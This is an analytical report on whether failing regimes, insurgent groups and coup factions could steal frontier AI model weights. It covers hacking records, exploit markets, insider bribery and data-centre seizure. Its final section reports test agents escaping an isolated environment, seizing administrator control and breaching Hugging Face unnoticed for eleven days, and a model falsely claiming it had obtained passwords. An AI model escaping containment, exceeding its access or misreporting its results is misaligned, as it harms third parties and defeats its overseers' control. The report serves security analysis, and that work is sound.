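Defectors helped the Cyber Partisans mostly after the break-ins. ByPol, an organisation of former Belarusian police officers, knew how the regime worked and could explain, check and distribute the stolen files. There is no public evidence that a defector let the hackers into the railway's or Aeroflot's systems. But the hackers hide their methods, and they would certainly hide a helper who still worked at the target.

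Local knowledge probably mattered more. The hackers share a language with their targets and know their institutions, so they could read an internal document and see at once which office or contractor to try next. They would have to learn all this from scratch at an American AI company. Skilled technology workers might manage it, but it would take up part of the few months an OC3 operation lasts.

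Poor defences helped the group most. Its spokesperson, Yuliana Shemetovets, told Kirichenko (2025, *In the digital shadows, Belarusian cyber partisans unnerve Lukashenka*) that Belarus still lacked the skilled people to defend itself. Aeroflot spent the equivalent of $10.8 million on cybersecurity in 2024, but it had divided the responsibility between two departments with separate budgets and contractors. An AI company that grows very fast could do the same, so a big security budget is only moderately reassuring.

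The group and Silent Crow also attacked Rosstat, the Russian statistics agency, in November 2026. They described it as better protected than Aeroflot. They say they got in about six months earlier, spent four months moving quietly through the network, and gained access to about 25,000 devices, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Russia's statistics agency confirms cyberattack claimed by Belarusian and Ukrainian hackers*. Rosstat confirmed the attack but said it had found no evidence that anyone had compromised its databases.

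The Cyber Partisans can also stay hidden in a network for months, as a thief of model weights would need to. *Belarusian hacktivists spent two years inside Russian healthcare network, researchers say* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Russian security firm Solar discovered the group in a healthcare network in December 2025 and found traces going back to early 2024. The group had accessed medical data but destroyed nothing. In *Belarusian hacktivists admit to 2023 breach of Russian state healthcare network* (Antoniuk, 2026), the group says it entered in 2023, took full control with little effort, and left after some months because the network wasn't a priority. If Solar is right, the group stayed hidden for nearly two years, and even by its own account nobody caught it at the time.

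The group also claims to have reached heating systems with no internet connection at Grodno Azot, a Belarusian fertiliser maker. RAND gives an OC3 operation only a 20 to 40 percent chance of crossing into an isolated network, so this would be a notable success. But a fertiliser plant probably guards its heating far less carefully than an AI developer would guard an isolated copy of its weights.

State help is harder to rule out in the Aeroflot and Rosstat operations than in the railway attack, because the Cyber Partisans pass stolen data to Ukrainian intelligence and exchange access to networks with Ukrainian hackers, and nobody knows who backs Silent Crow. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher, warned in 2022 that governments can pose as activist hackers, but he thought the Cyber Partisans looked like a grassroots effort.

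The record places the group firmly at OC3. Reaching OC4 would take about a hundred people, and the group has trouble finding suitable recruits. Kirichenko quotes Shemetovets as saying that many volunteers don't stay long because the work is dangerous and often monotonous. Agents of the Belarusian KGB have also tried to join by posing as IT experts, so the group may spend up to six months checking a recruit. A movement that has to vet people this carefully can't grow from ten hackers to a hundred during a war.

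These hackers also have good reasons to leave American companies alone. They rely on donors, and their spokesperson lives in New York and has taken part in talks at the US State Department. Equally skilled hackers in a movement hostile to the United States wouldn't have these reasons.

### Late adopters

CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* gives reasons to expect that even a movement with ten good hackers wouldn't spend months of their time on stealing a model. Terrorist groups are mostly conservative about technology, because a failed experiment wastes scarce money, embarrasses the group and may reveal its members to the police. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for more than 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the last decade. When groups do change their methods, they usually adopt something that companies or governments have already proved. In 2023, for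 example, the Pakistan-based group Lashkar-e-Taiba used a drone to drop one of its members into Punjab.

In their hacking, these movements have relied heavily on existing tools and known flaws. The makers of GuardZoo started from spyware that had leaked five years earlier, and Lebanese Cedar used old flaws and many free tools. Even the Cyber Partisans usually rework well-known tools, according to Shemetovets. No account of these operations describes a movement using a zero-day.

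Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, agrees that terrorists tend to adopt technology late but warns against relying on the delay. In 2007 he and his colleagues at West Point wondered why al-Qaeda was neglecting social media, and three years later the group was adopting it in earnest. He also argues that militants will accept imprecise tools that an army would reject, and that they badly need something to improve their odds. Fishman co-founded a company that sells safety services to AI developers and acknowledges his commercial interest in the subject, but the al-Qaeda example is still a good one.

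These views conflict less than they seem to, because both expect armed groups to use a technology once it is cheap and others have shown that it works. Stealing frontier weights doesn't yet meet either condition. Hamas could use the same spyware on one soldier after another, but a thief has to plan a break-in around one developer's network, and much of that work would be useless against the next. So CSIS's argument fits the present situation better. If somebody published a cheap method that worked against several developers, al-Qaeda's three years would be a more realistic guide to how long the delay might last.

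### What the public record leaves out

As with the intelligence services, secrecy may make these grades too low. Kirichenko quotes Shemetovets as saying that the group can't disclose its most significant hacks because it has to protect its access. In October 2026 the group claimed to be inside hundreds of IT systems in Russia and Belarus, but nobody can check this claim. The Moscow health breach became public only because Solar found it. We know only about the Hamas spyware campaigns that somebody caught, and Hamas may have run better ones that are still secret.

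Publicity also distorts the record in the other direction. Groups that hack for political effect have reason to overstate the scale of their attacks, their victims have reason to understate it, and outsiders can rarely check either account.

Hidden OC3 operations by armed movements therefore seem quite likely, but hidden OC4 operations seem much less likely. A movement can conceal a break-in for years, but a hundred specialists are harder to hide because they need salaries, equipment and somewhere safe to work, and some would eventually defect or boast.

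| Movement | Best-documented operation | Help from outside | Likely grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamas | Spyware on Israeli soldiers' phones | Money and havens from states; help with hacking unclear | Low OC3 |
| Hezbollah, if it ran Lebanese Cedar | Long intrusions at telephone and hosting companies | Possibly the Lebanese government | OC3 |
| Houthi-aligned hackers | GuardZoo spyware on soldiers' phones | Leaked code; no state help known | OC2 |
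| Islamic State | Publication of data stolen by Ferizi | A volunteer did the hacking | OC2 at most |
| Belarusian Cyber Partisans | Railway, Aeroflot and Rosstat attacks | Donors and Ukrainian partners | OC3 |

### Coup factions

What a coup faction can do depends on which units its members command. The officers who took power in Niger and Gabon in 2023 led presidential guards, which put them close to the president but gave them no known hackers. A faction that includes the head of a signals or intelligence unit, as some past factions have, would be a more serious threat.

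General Erich Fellgiebel, who was in charge of the German army's communications, took part in the 20 July 1944 plot to kill Hitler. His task was to cut off Hitler's headquarters after the bomb went off, but even in his position he couldn't control every line. Hitler survived, and that evening he spoke by telephone to an officer in Berlin and ordered him to crush the coup.

Hans Oster, another opponent of Hitler, had a senior post in German military intelligence. From 1938 he and a few trusted colleagues used the agency as cover for plotting against the government. In 1942 they got a group of Jews to Switzerland by passing them off as agents. Investigators traced the group's spending of foreign currency, and by the spring of 1943 they had arrested some of Oster's circle and forced him out. So a faction can secretly use an intelligence service for its own purposes for years, but Oster's circle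 was small and its unauthorised spending gave it away.

By the general staff's count, about 8,650 soldiers took part in the attempted coup in Turkey on 15 July 2016, with fighter jets, helicopters and tanks. The officers behind it captured the chief of the general staff, made a state television presenter read their statement and attacked the satellite operator's station near Ankara. They coordinated much of this in an ordinary WhatsApp group. An officer had told the intelligence service about the plot that afternoon, so the plotters had to start hours early. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan appealed to the public by video call on a private television channel, and by morning the coup had failed.

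The Turkish government blamed the coup on followers of the preacher Fethullah Gülen, who denied involvement. Before the coup, prosecutors had accused staff at a state research institute and the telecommunications authority of listening in on the encrypted phones of the president and prime minister, and the government blamed Gülen's followers for that too. If the accusation was true, the network had technical reach inside the state, but only within its own country, like a failing regime's surveillance.

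Many of the Turkish conscripts later said their officers had told them the operation was an exercise. The head of a hacking unit could similarly use a large team without revealing the plot to it, by ordering the theft of a model as if it were an official assignment. The hackers wouldn't need to know who wanted the files, so the commander would only have to deceive superiors and auditors. That might work for a few weeks or months, but a government normally wants to approve an attack on a major American company in advance.

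The faction would also need the state to already have a skilled enough hacking unit, and most countries with frequent coups have no known hackers above OC2. In Iran or Russia, a plotter in the right post might briefly direct an OC4 team. But a stolen model is of little use for arresting a president or holding a television station. A faction therefore has a much better reason to attempt the theft after it has won, when it controls the whole intelligence service and no longer needs to hide the operation from its own government.

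## Could they buy the skills, recruit an insider or seize a data centre?

A failing regime or insurgent group without good hackers could buy tools or hire hackers, recruit someone who works for the developer, or seize a data centre that holds a copy of the weights. Recruiting an insider looks the most promising. Money can pay for much of a break-in, but the most capable sellers deal mainly with governments, and soldiers who seized a data centre would probably find encrypted files.

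### What is for sale?

Stolen logins are the cheapest item on the market. In 2021 hackers told the news site Motherboard that they had paid $10 for a stolen browser cookie, which let them into the internal chat system of the video game company Electronic Arts. They then fooled the company's IT support and stole 780 gigabytes of data, including the source code of a football game. A three-terabyte model compressed to a quarter of its size would be slightly smaller, at 750 gigabytes.

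Criminals known as access brokers sell ready-made entry to company networks. In 2025 the security firm Rapid7 put their average asking price at about $2,700, and many offers were under $1,000. But brokers sell whatever access they happen to have, so a buyer who wants access to a particular company in California may never find it for sale. Security firms also watch these markets and warn victims.

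Hiring hackers costs more. US prosecutors said in March 2025 that i-Soon, a Chinese contractor, had charged Chinese state agencies between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. Reuters has described Indian companies that did similar work for private investigators, mostly through phishing. Frontier model weights are not kept in email inboxes, and there is no public record of these companies copying a large, closely guarded file. A government on good terms with Beijing might be able to hire a company like i-Soon, but probably not without Beijing finding out.

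Phone spyware costs far more. In a leaked offer from 2022, the European spyware group Intellexa asked €8 million for a system that could infect ten phones at a time. An executive of its Israeli competitor NSO testified that European governments had paid up to $7 million to hack 15 phones at once. Both companies say they sell only to governments. Yet in 2022 Lighthouse Reports and its partners reported that a private jet had delivered Intellexa's technology to the Rapid Support Forces, a Sudanese paramilitary force that has been fighting the country's army since April 2023. So an armed movement with enough money and the right contacts can get some of the best spyware available.

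Such spyware could reveal whom an engineer talks to, or something to blackmail them with. It would be less useful for getting past a physical security key. NSO says its customers can't use its main product against American phone numbers, and spyware companies have good reason to avoid American targets because the US government can cut them off from suppliers and banks.

Zero-days for phones are the most expensive. Crowdfense, a broker based in the United Arab Emirates, offered $5 million to $7 million in 2024 for a way into an iPhone, and a Russian broker, Operation Zero, offered up to $20 million in 2023. Brokers pay these prices to the people who find the flaws, so the final customers presumably pay more. The flaws a thief would need in an AI company's servers may well be cheaper, but one would rarely be enough.

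Sanctions and export controls make all of this harder to buy. The United States put NSO on a trade blacklist in 2021 and sanctioned Intellexa in 2024. Israel cut the number of countries to which its companies could sell such tools from 102 to 37, according to the Israeli newspaper Calcalist. Under American law, anyone who knowingly supplies a designated terrorist organisation risks up to 20 years in prison. The Sudanese delivery shows that buyers can get around some of these controls, but they need middlemen, who add expense and delay and may inform on them. Sellers who ignore American law often answer to another state, which may not want a rebel movement to have the product.

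### The executive who sold to Russia

Even the tools of Western intelligence agencies sometimes reach the market. Peter Williams, an Australian, ran Trenchant, a division of the American defence company L3Harris that makes hacking tools for the US government and its allies. He pleaded guilty in October 2025 to stealing trade secrets. Between 2022 and 2025 he had taken at least eight components of these tools and sold them to a Russian broker, which US authorities identified as Operation Zero. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to more than seven years in prison, and the United States sanctioned the broker.

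Prosecutors said Williams received about $1.3 million in cryptocurrency, while his employer put its loss at $35 million. He therefore got roughly $160,000 per component, well within the $1 million budget of an OC3 operation. But a rebel movement would have had trouble making the same purchase. Operation Zero advertised openly, so Williams knew where to find it, and it could resell to the Russian government. He also agreed to provide technical support, which suggests that even a professional buyer needed help using the tools.

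The case is also an example of insider theft. Williams had broad access to a secure internal network and carried the files out on an external drive. While he was stealing from the company, he was also overseeing its inquiry into a leak. A company that makes secret tools for spies presumably takes more care than most, yet it took about three years to catch him. But his files were much smaller than a frontier model, and he didn't need a colleague's approval to copy them.

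### What have small crews reached?

The hacking group Lapsus$ broke into Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung without state backing or expensive tools, mainly by deceiving or paying people. In March 2022, British police investigating the group arrested seven people aged 16 to 21.

The group got less from some of its victims than the headlines suggested. Nevo and colleagues write that a breach of Okta, which manages logins for other companies, gave the group access to 366 companies, but Okta later concluded that the intruders had controlled one workstation for 25 minutes and looked into two customers' accounts. At Microsoft, they copied some source code through a single account but, according to the company, no customer data. They announced the break-in while it was under way, which helped Microsoft stop it. The group claimed to have taken a terabyte of data from Nvidia, the chip designer, but published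 only a small part of it.

A US government review board studied Lapsus$ and similar groups in 2023. It found that companies with several layers of mature defences had resisted them best, and that secure login methods helped a lot. Leading AI developers now have both, so a similar group would probably have less success against them today than Lapsus$ had against its targets in 2022.

Such crews still reach the developers' suppliers. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that attackers had broken into Mixpanel, which analysed traffic on one of OpenAI's websites, and taken the names and email addresses of some business customers. They didn't get into OpenAI's own systems. A customer list can help attackers with their next deception, but they would still be far from obtaining the weights.

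A failing regime or insurgent group could try to hire such a crew. Its members would be risky partners, because they boast, cheat their customers and sometimes cooperate with the police. A crew that copied a frontier model could also sell it to a richer buyer or demand a ransom from the developer.

### Do embattled actors have the money?

Some failing regimes and insurgents have plenty of money. UN experts have estimated the Houthis' revenue, and the US Treasury has done the same for al-Shabaab, an armed Islamist movement in Somalia. Researchers at King's College London estimated the Islamic State's income as it lost territory. The Financial Times traced banknotes that Assad's central bank flew to Moscow. The table compares these sums with RAND's budget limits of $1 million for an OC3 operation and $10 million for an OC4 operation.

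| Actor | Reported money | OC3 budgets it would cover | OC4 budgets it would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houthis | At least $1.8 billion in 2019 | 1,800 | 180 |
| Islamic State | Up to $870 million in 2016 | 870 | 87 |
| Assad's government | About $250 million in cash, 2018–2019 | 250 | 25 |
| Al-Shabaab | More than $100 million a year | 100 | 10 |

Most of this money was already committed to wages, weapons and patronage, but any of the four could have paid for an OC3 operation with 1 percent of the sum shown. Smaller movements couldn't, and a coup faction would have to divert money without its own government noticing.

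For the richer actors, the main obstacle is finding skilled people, not money. They would need somebody who could judge whether a tool works, fit it to one company's network and keep the operation secret for months. People who can do that are scarce even in rich countries, and most of them can earn a good living without working for a movement under sanctions. Purchases could probably turn a weak OC2 team into a decent OC3 one, but they seem unlikely to produce an OC4 team.

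### Why bribery is easier than placing a candidate

RAND gives OC3 attackers a 4 out of 5 for bribery but only a 1 for getting their own candidate hired. Placing a candidate takes long preparation. A large intelligence service can spread that work over many targets because employers look for similar qualities, but a movement that wants one model from one company would have to do all that preparation for a single attempt.

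Bribery targets someone who already works for the developer. Nevo and colleagues argue that it is less risky for the attacker than most people assume, because the recruiter can lie about who they are and what they want. An engineer who would never help a militia might help someone who claims to be campaigning for more openness in AI, or for slower progress. Some recruits don't realise they are doing anything wrong. If the engineer reports the approach, the developer may still not learn who was behind it.

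A poor state can be good at recruiting insiders. Cuba recruited Ana Montes through her opposition to American policy in Central America, shortly before she joined the US Defense Intelligence Agency. She became a senior analyst there and spied for well over a decade. Nevo and colleagues list her case under bribery and cooperation, but because Cuba recruited her before she joined, it was also partly candidate placement.

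Extortion takes little skill. Even minor criminals can find out where somebody lives and threaten them. A failing regime may also control the town where an engineer's parents live, which gives it an advantage over an ordinary criminal gang. But only a handful of people at each developer can copy the weights, and perhaps none of them has family in that country.

Publicly reported bribes have been small and have bought only limited access. In November 2025 hackers said they had agreed to pay $25,000 to an employee of CrowdStrike, a security company, who shared pictures of internal screens. CrowdStrike fired the employee and said nobody had got into its systems. Earlier that year the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed support staff abroad to copy customer records. Those staff had no access to customers' money.

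Engineers at AI companies earn far more than support staff. The Hacker News' *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Detained in Spy Device Case as Saudi Royal Contacts Emerge* (2026) gives one OpenAI engineer's base salary as $385,000 a year, plus stock. Even if an OC3 operation spent its entire $1 million budget on a bribe, it would be offering about two and a half years of that salary to someone who would face a serious risk of prison. An embattled actor would probably do better recruiting somebody with a grievance, a cause or a frightened family.

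### Linwei Ding at Google

The best-documented theft by an insider at a leading AI company was by Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer whom Google hired in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI supercomputers to a personal cloud account. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) adds that he was negotiating at the time to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and that he later founded his own. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

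In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. One of his lawyers had told the jury that he "never used" the files and "never transferred them," according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

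In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions but upheld the others, The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reports. The theft had been "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, and the evidence didn't prove that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to a year minus one day in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, and in October the US State Department sanctioned his business network, MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports.

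If the judge's description is right, the case is worrying for Google, because a disorganised man working alone copied confidential files for almost a year at one of the world's most experienced technology companies. His sentence is also unlikely to deter someone threatened by an armed movement.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

In a more recent case that has not yet come to trial, Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025, has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting private conversations and is presumed innocent. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found a recorder hidden in toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room on 30 September 2026. Its contents were encrypted, and OpenAI determined that it had been there for about two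 days. Executives often discussed unpublished research and dealings with governments in the room, which Alfozan was not authorised to use for meetings.

OpenAI says nobody took model weights, source code or customer data. Constantin (2026), in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*, noted in mid-October that prosecutors had not alleged that a foreign government directed the engineer, but they have since described several Saudi connections. In a filing that month, they said a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia, and that he replied he wouldn't leave OpenAI until his stock vested. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports a further allegation that a Saudi military official bought the plane tickets the engineer's wife and son used to leave the country.

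In late November prosecutors also alleged that Alfozan was affiliated with the Saudi government, had uploaded files to Dropbox and had photographed confidential files (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). But they had not charged him with espionage, and on 24 November a judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," the judge said (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case*). The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* attributes the decision to insufficient evidence that he was spying for Riyadh. His trial will begin on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*).

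The recorder could pick up plans and research ideas but not weights, whoever planted it. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether an insider could copy a model. But it suggests that an employee with no special access can get close to a company's most sensitive conversations, from which a thief could learn where the weights are or who handles them.

### How much could one insider copy?

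RAND's SL3 example sets a quota of one gigabyte a month for researchers. If a failing regime or insurgent group recruited one of the few people who work with the weights, that person could send out six gigabytes in six months at that rate, or 0.6 percent of a one-terabyte model.

The same quota would hardly have slowed Ding. As plain text, 2,000 pages take up about six megabytes, a thousandth of those six gigabytes.

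A recruit could instead ask for permission to make a full copy. If a second person has to approve the request, the actor must recruit or deceive that person too. Recruiting two helpers is harder than recruiting one. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one in ten of the people the actor approaches would help, three in ten would report the approach, and the rest would refuse but keep quiet. The chance of finding one helper before anybody reports is then 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3), or 25 percent. The chance of finding two is about 6 percent, and of finding three less than 2 percent.

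Deceiving the approver is probably easier. Researchers move large files for legitimate reasons, and a colleague who gets such requests every week may approve one more without much thought. The developer would still have a record of who asked and who approved, which would worry an employee who hopes to keep the job but might not worry one who is flying out the next morning. Logs can only prevent a theft if someone reads them before the copying finishes.

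The most dangerous recruits may therefore be the people who run the controls. An administrator who can change the limits, silence an alert or create a new account could help outside hackers a great deal without personally copying the weights. Williams came close to this position because he had wide access and a role in investigating leaks.

### Where are weights kept abroad?

A failing regime or coup faction could get frontier weights by seizing a data centre only if one that held them stood on its territory. Few such actors have had that chance, although copies of the weights have spread. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes an October 2023 statement by OpenAI that it shared the weights of its unreleased models only with Microsoft. OpenAI has since signed up several more cloud companies and announced large data centres in Abu Dhabi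 and Norway.

Customers abroad often want their data to stay in their own region, so the models have to run there too. Amazon offers Anthropic's models from data centres in Europe and Asia, and Microsoft does the same with OpenAI's. Google also lets some customers run its Gemini models on their own premises, on equipment with no internet connection. Early customers for this included Singaporean government agencies. The companies don't publish which weights are in which building, but a machine can't run a model without having the weights in its memory.

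Nearly all the known hosts are stable, and none of the five failing regimes compared earlier is among them. This could change, since a data centre may operate for decades and a government can fall quickly, as Assad's did in eleven days. Iranian drones already damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. Drones can destroy a copy of the weights, but an actor that wants to use the weights has to capture the building more or less intact.

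### What would soldiers find inside?

Whoever controls the area around a data centre could easily get in. Nevo and colleagues recount that on the day of Myanmar's coup in 2021, armed soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held employees at gunpoint if they resisted. RAND's low scores for military takeover reflect the difficulty and cost of attacking another country, whereas a host government can send the police with a warrant.

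The files on the disks would almost certainly be encrypted. Even RAND's lowest benchmark requires encryption with keys of at least 128 bits, and a computer that tried a trillion such keys a second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all. The soldiers would therefore need the key, which a careful developer keeps in a separate system, preferably in another country. If they switched the machines off to carry them away, any keys in the memory would soon disappear, and the soldiers would have expensive chips but no way to read the disks.

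Machines that are still running are harder for the developer to protect, because a chip ordinarily has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them. Developers can reduce the risk with confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps the decrypted data in a sealed-off part of the machine and receives the key only after proving that it runs approved software. In 2025 university researchers broke several such systems with equipment that cost less than $1,000, but they needed physical access to the machines. A host government has that access, but it would still need specialists who could break the protection on that particular hardware before the developer cut it off.

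Companies have cut off a raided office before. Uber had a system called Ripley that let staff in San Francisco lock computers in its foreign offices when the police arrived. Bloomberg reported that Uber used it at least two dozen times in 2015 and 2016. An AI developer could similarly withdraw the keys, cancel local staff's logins and order the machines to erase their memory.

According to Reuters, Myanmar's soldiers entered the data centres to cut internet cables, a common move in a coup. Cutting the cables would also block any remote order to shut down. The safest design makes a machine stop by itself when it loses contact with the key system for more than a few minutes. Nobody outside the leading developers knows how many of their foreign sites work this way. A site that Google has deliberately cut off from the internet can't rely on a distant key system, so its protection depends on the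 hardware and on whatever keys are in the building.

Local employees might not be able to help even at gunpoint, because a technician who replaces broken servers has no need for the keys to the weights. But a regime that held staff with wider privileges, or their families, could force those staff to use their logins before headquarters noticed.

A host government would gain more from quiet access than from an open raid. Nevo and colleagues warn that encryption alone doesn't stop someone who can touch the machines, because the intruder can plant a device and wait for a legitimate user to unlock the data. This wouldn't work after a raid, because no legitimate user would come back. If the host instead sent in a few technicians disguised as maintenance workers, the developer would keep supplying its keys, but the host would need patience and hardware experts, and a collapsing regime runs short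 of both.

A coup faction would have even less chance, because the developer would have heard about the coup before the faction could spare soldiers to seize a data centre.

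## Does AI that can hack put theft within their reach?

An AI model that does the work of skilled attackers could make up for the shortage of skilled people that holds back even the richer failing regimes and insurgents. By RAND's definitions, an OC3 operation takes about five person-years of labour and an OC4 operation about a hundred. If each of the ten hackers in an OC3 operation could direct AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) doing the work of twenty people, the team would match the labour of an OC4 operation in its usual six months. The argument fails if the models aren't that good, or if these regimes and insurgents can't get hold of them.

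### Zero Energy

The best public evidence of how well models hack comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on the simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built the network with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted weak route, so the models had to find their own.

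| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

No human helped the models. AISI was struck that both Astra models did original research, forming hypotheses about the network, testing them and building their own tools. At the median cost, the $1 million budget of an OC3 operation would pay for nearly 6,000 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra. Twelve successes out of twelve don't prove that the model always succeeds, since a model that succeeds 78 percent of the time would get the same result about one time in twenty. Even that rate would be remarkable against a network designed to keep intruders out.

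The conditions favoured the attacker, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking. The network had automatic security controls, but no staff were watching for intruders and responding. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, which put them roughly in the position of an attacker who already has a foothold, though they had no passwords. The network was smaller than most companies', which meant less to search but also fewer ways in.

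The test left out the first stage of a theft, getting a foothold, but OC3 attackers already do that well. It also had no security staff, which matters more because the test therefore provides no evidence that a model could stay hidden long enough to copy the weights out.

Progress during 2026 was very fast. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an easier simulation with a planted route. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours to complete the attack, and it couldn't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended network. By mid-November, GPT-6.2 Astra was succeeding every time on a harder network that AISI had expected models to take much longer to beat.

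AISI says its results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical", the top level of hacking ability on the company's own scale. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that, without human help, can develop working zero-day attacks against many well-protected critical systems or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when told only the general goal. Even so, the models can't break into everything. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

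### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's models carried out the July 2026 intrusion that Hugging Face had to investigate with an open-weight model. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research model that it never meant to release. It had disabled certain safeguards and put the agents in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. Starting on 8 July, the agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get out. They found login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and between 11 and 13 July they got into the company's main systems. They gained administrator-level control of one group of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents were looking for help with their test questions, and OpenAI had not intended any of this.

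The agents had already broken into some of OpenAI's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) relays the company's account of how they jointly exploited a flaw in the infrastructure behind the tests. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on duty traced the activity to a test and said there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, investigators found that the agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, made some fixes and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents were on the public internet the next day. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

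One of the world's leading AI companies did not notice for eleven days that its own agents had escaped. At 10 megabytes a second, a thief could copy a one-terabyte model nine times in that time. The agents also found at least two previously unknown flaws, or zero-days, in the same product within about two weeks. RAND's layered defences rely on an attacker running out of zero-days, but an attacker with agents like these might keep finding new ones.

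An outside thief would have a harder time, though. OpenAI itself had put the agents inside its research environment, and staff running hacking tests expect to see hacking. The company says the monitoring it uses for its public products would have flagged the behaviour. Its weights are presumably also better guarded than a test environment.

The attack was far from stealthy. The agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer, according to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). Most of the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords.

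### What have hackers done with AI so far?

Criminals and state hackers were using AI in real attacks before any of these tests. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its Claude Code tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms.

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a campaign against about 30 organisations by a group that it believed worked for the Chinese state. It estimated that AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in only for a few important decisions. If that is right, each person accomplished about five to ten times as much as they could have alone, so ten hackers could do the work of 50 to 100. This is less than the twentyfold increase an OC3 group would need to match an OC4 operation, but it isn't far off. The five- to tenfold figure may also be too high, because some of the AI's work was useless. Claude sometimes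 claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and only a few of the break-ins succeeded.

By late 2026 such attacks had become common. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen a clear increase since September. Attackers were combining ready-made AI hacking software with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones. They reportedly used one such program to break into the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

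The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses in these attacks was new and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The AI tools made so much noise that they were easy to detect, although later versions might be quieter. These attacks look like faster, cheaper OC2 and OC3 operations, not OC4 operations.

AI may therefore help the weakest actors most. If AI makes the lone professional in an OC2 operation five to ten times as productive, that person could do nearly as much as a small OC3 team. Myanmar's junta and the Houthi-aligned hackers, both graded OC2 on their public record, could reach that level with software that anyone can download. RAND's SL3 defences are meant to stop attackers at that level.

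### Who can get a model without safeguards?

AISI tested versions of Astra that ordinary customers can't use. In OpenAI's own test of attempts to trick the model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got through, but a break-in takes a long series of requests, and OpenAI sets stricter limits on accounts it considers risky and monitors them more closely.

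OpenAI offers approved security professionals a version of its model that refuses fewer requests, but still monitors how they use it. For a failing regime or insurgent group, corrupting an employee at an approved company may be easier than corrupting one of the few people who can copy the weights. Contractors with even less right to access used Mythos Preview for two weeks in April 2026. However, the developer can end such access as soon as it notices, possibly halfway through the operation.

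An actor with unrestricted use of GPT-6.2 Astra would already have much of what it wanted to steal. It would still lack a permanent copy, but with a few weeks of access it might find better uses for the model than attacking OpenAI.

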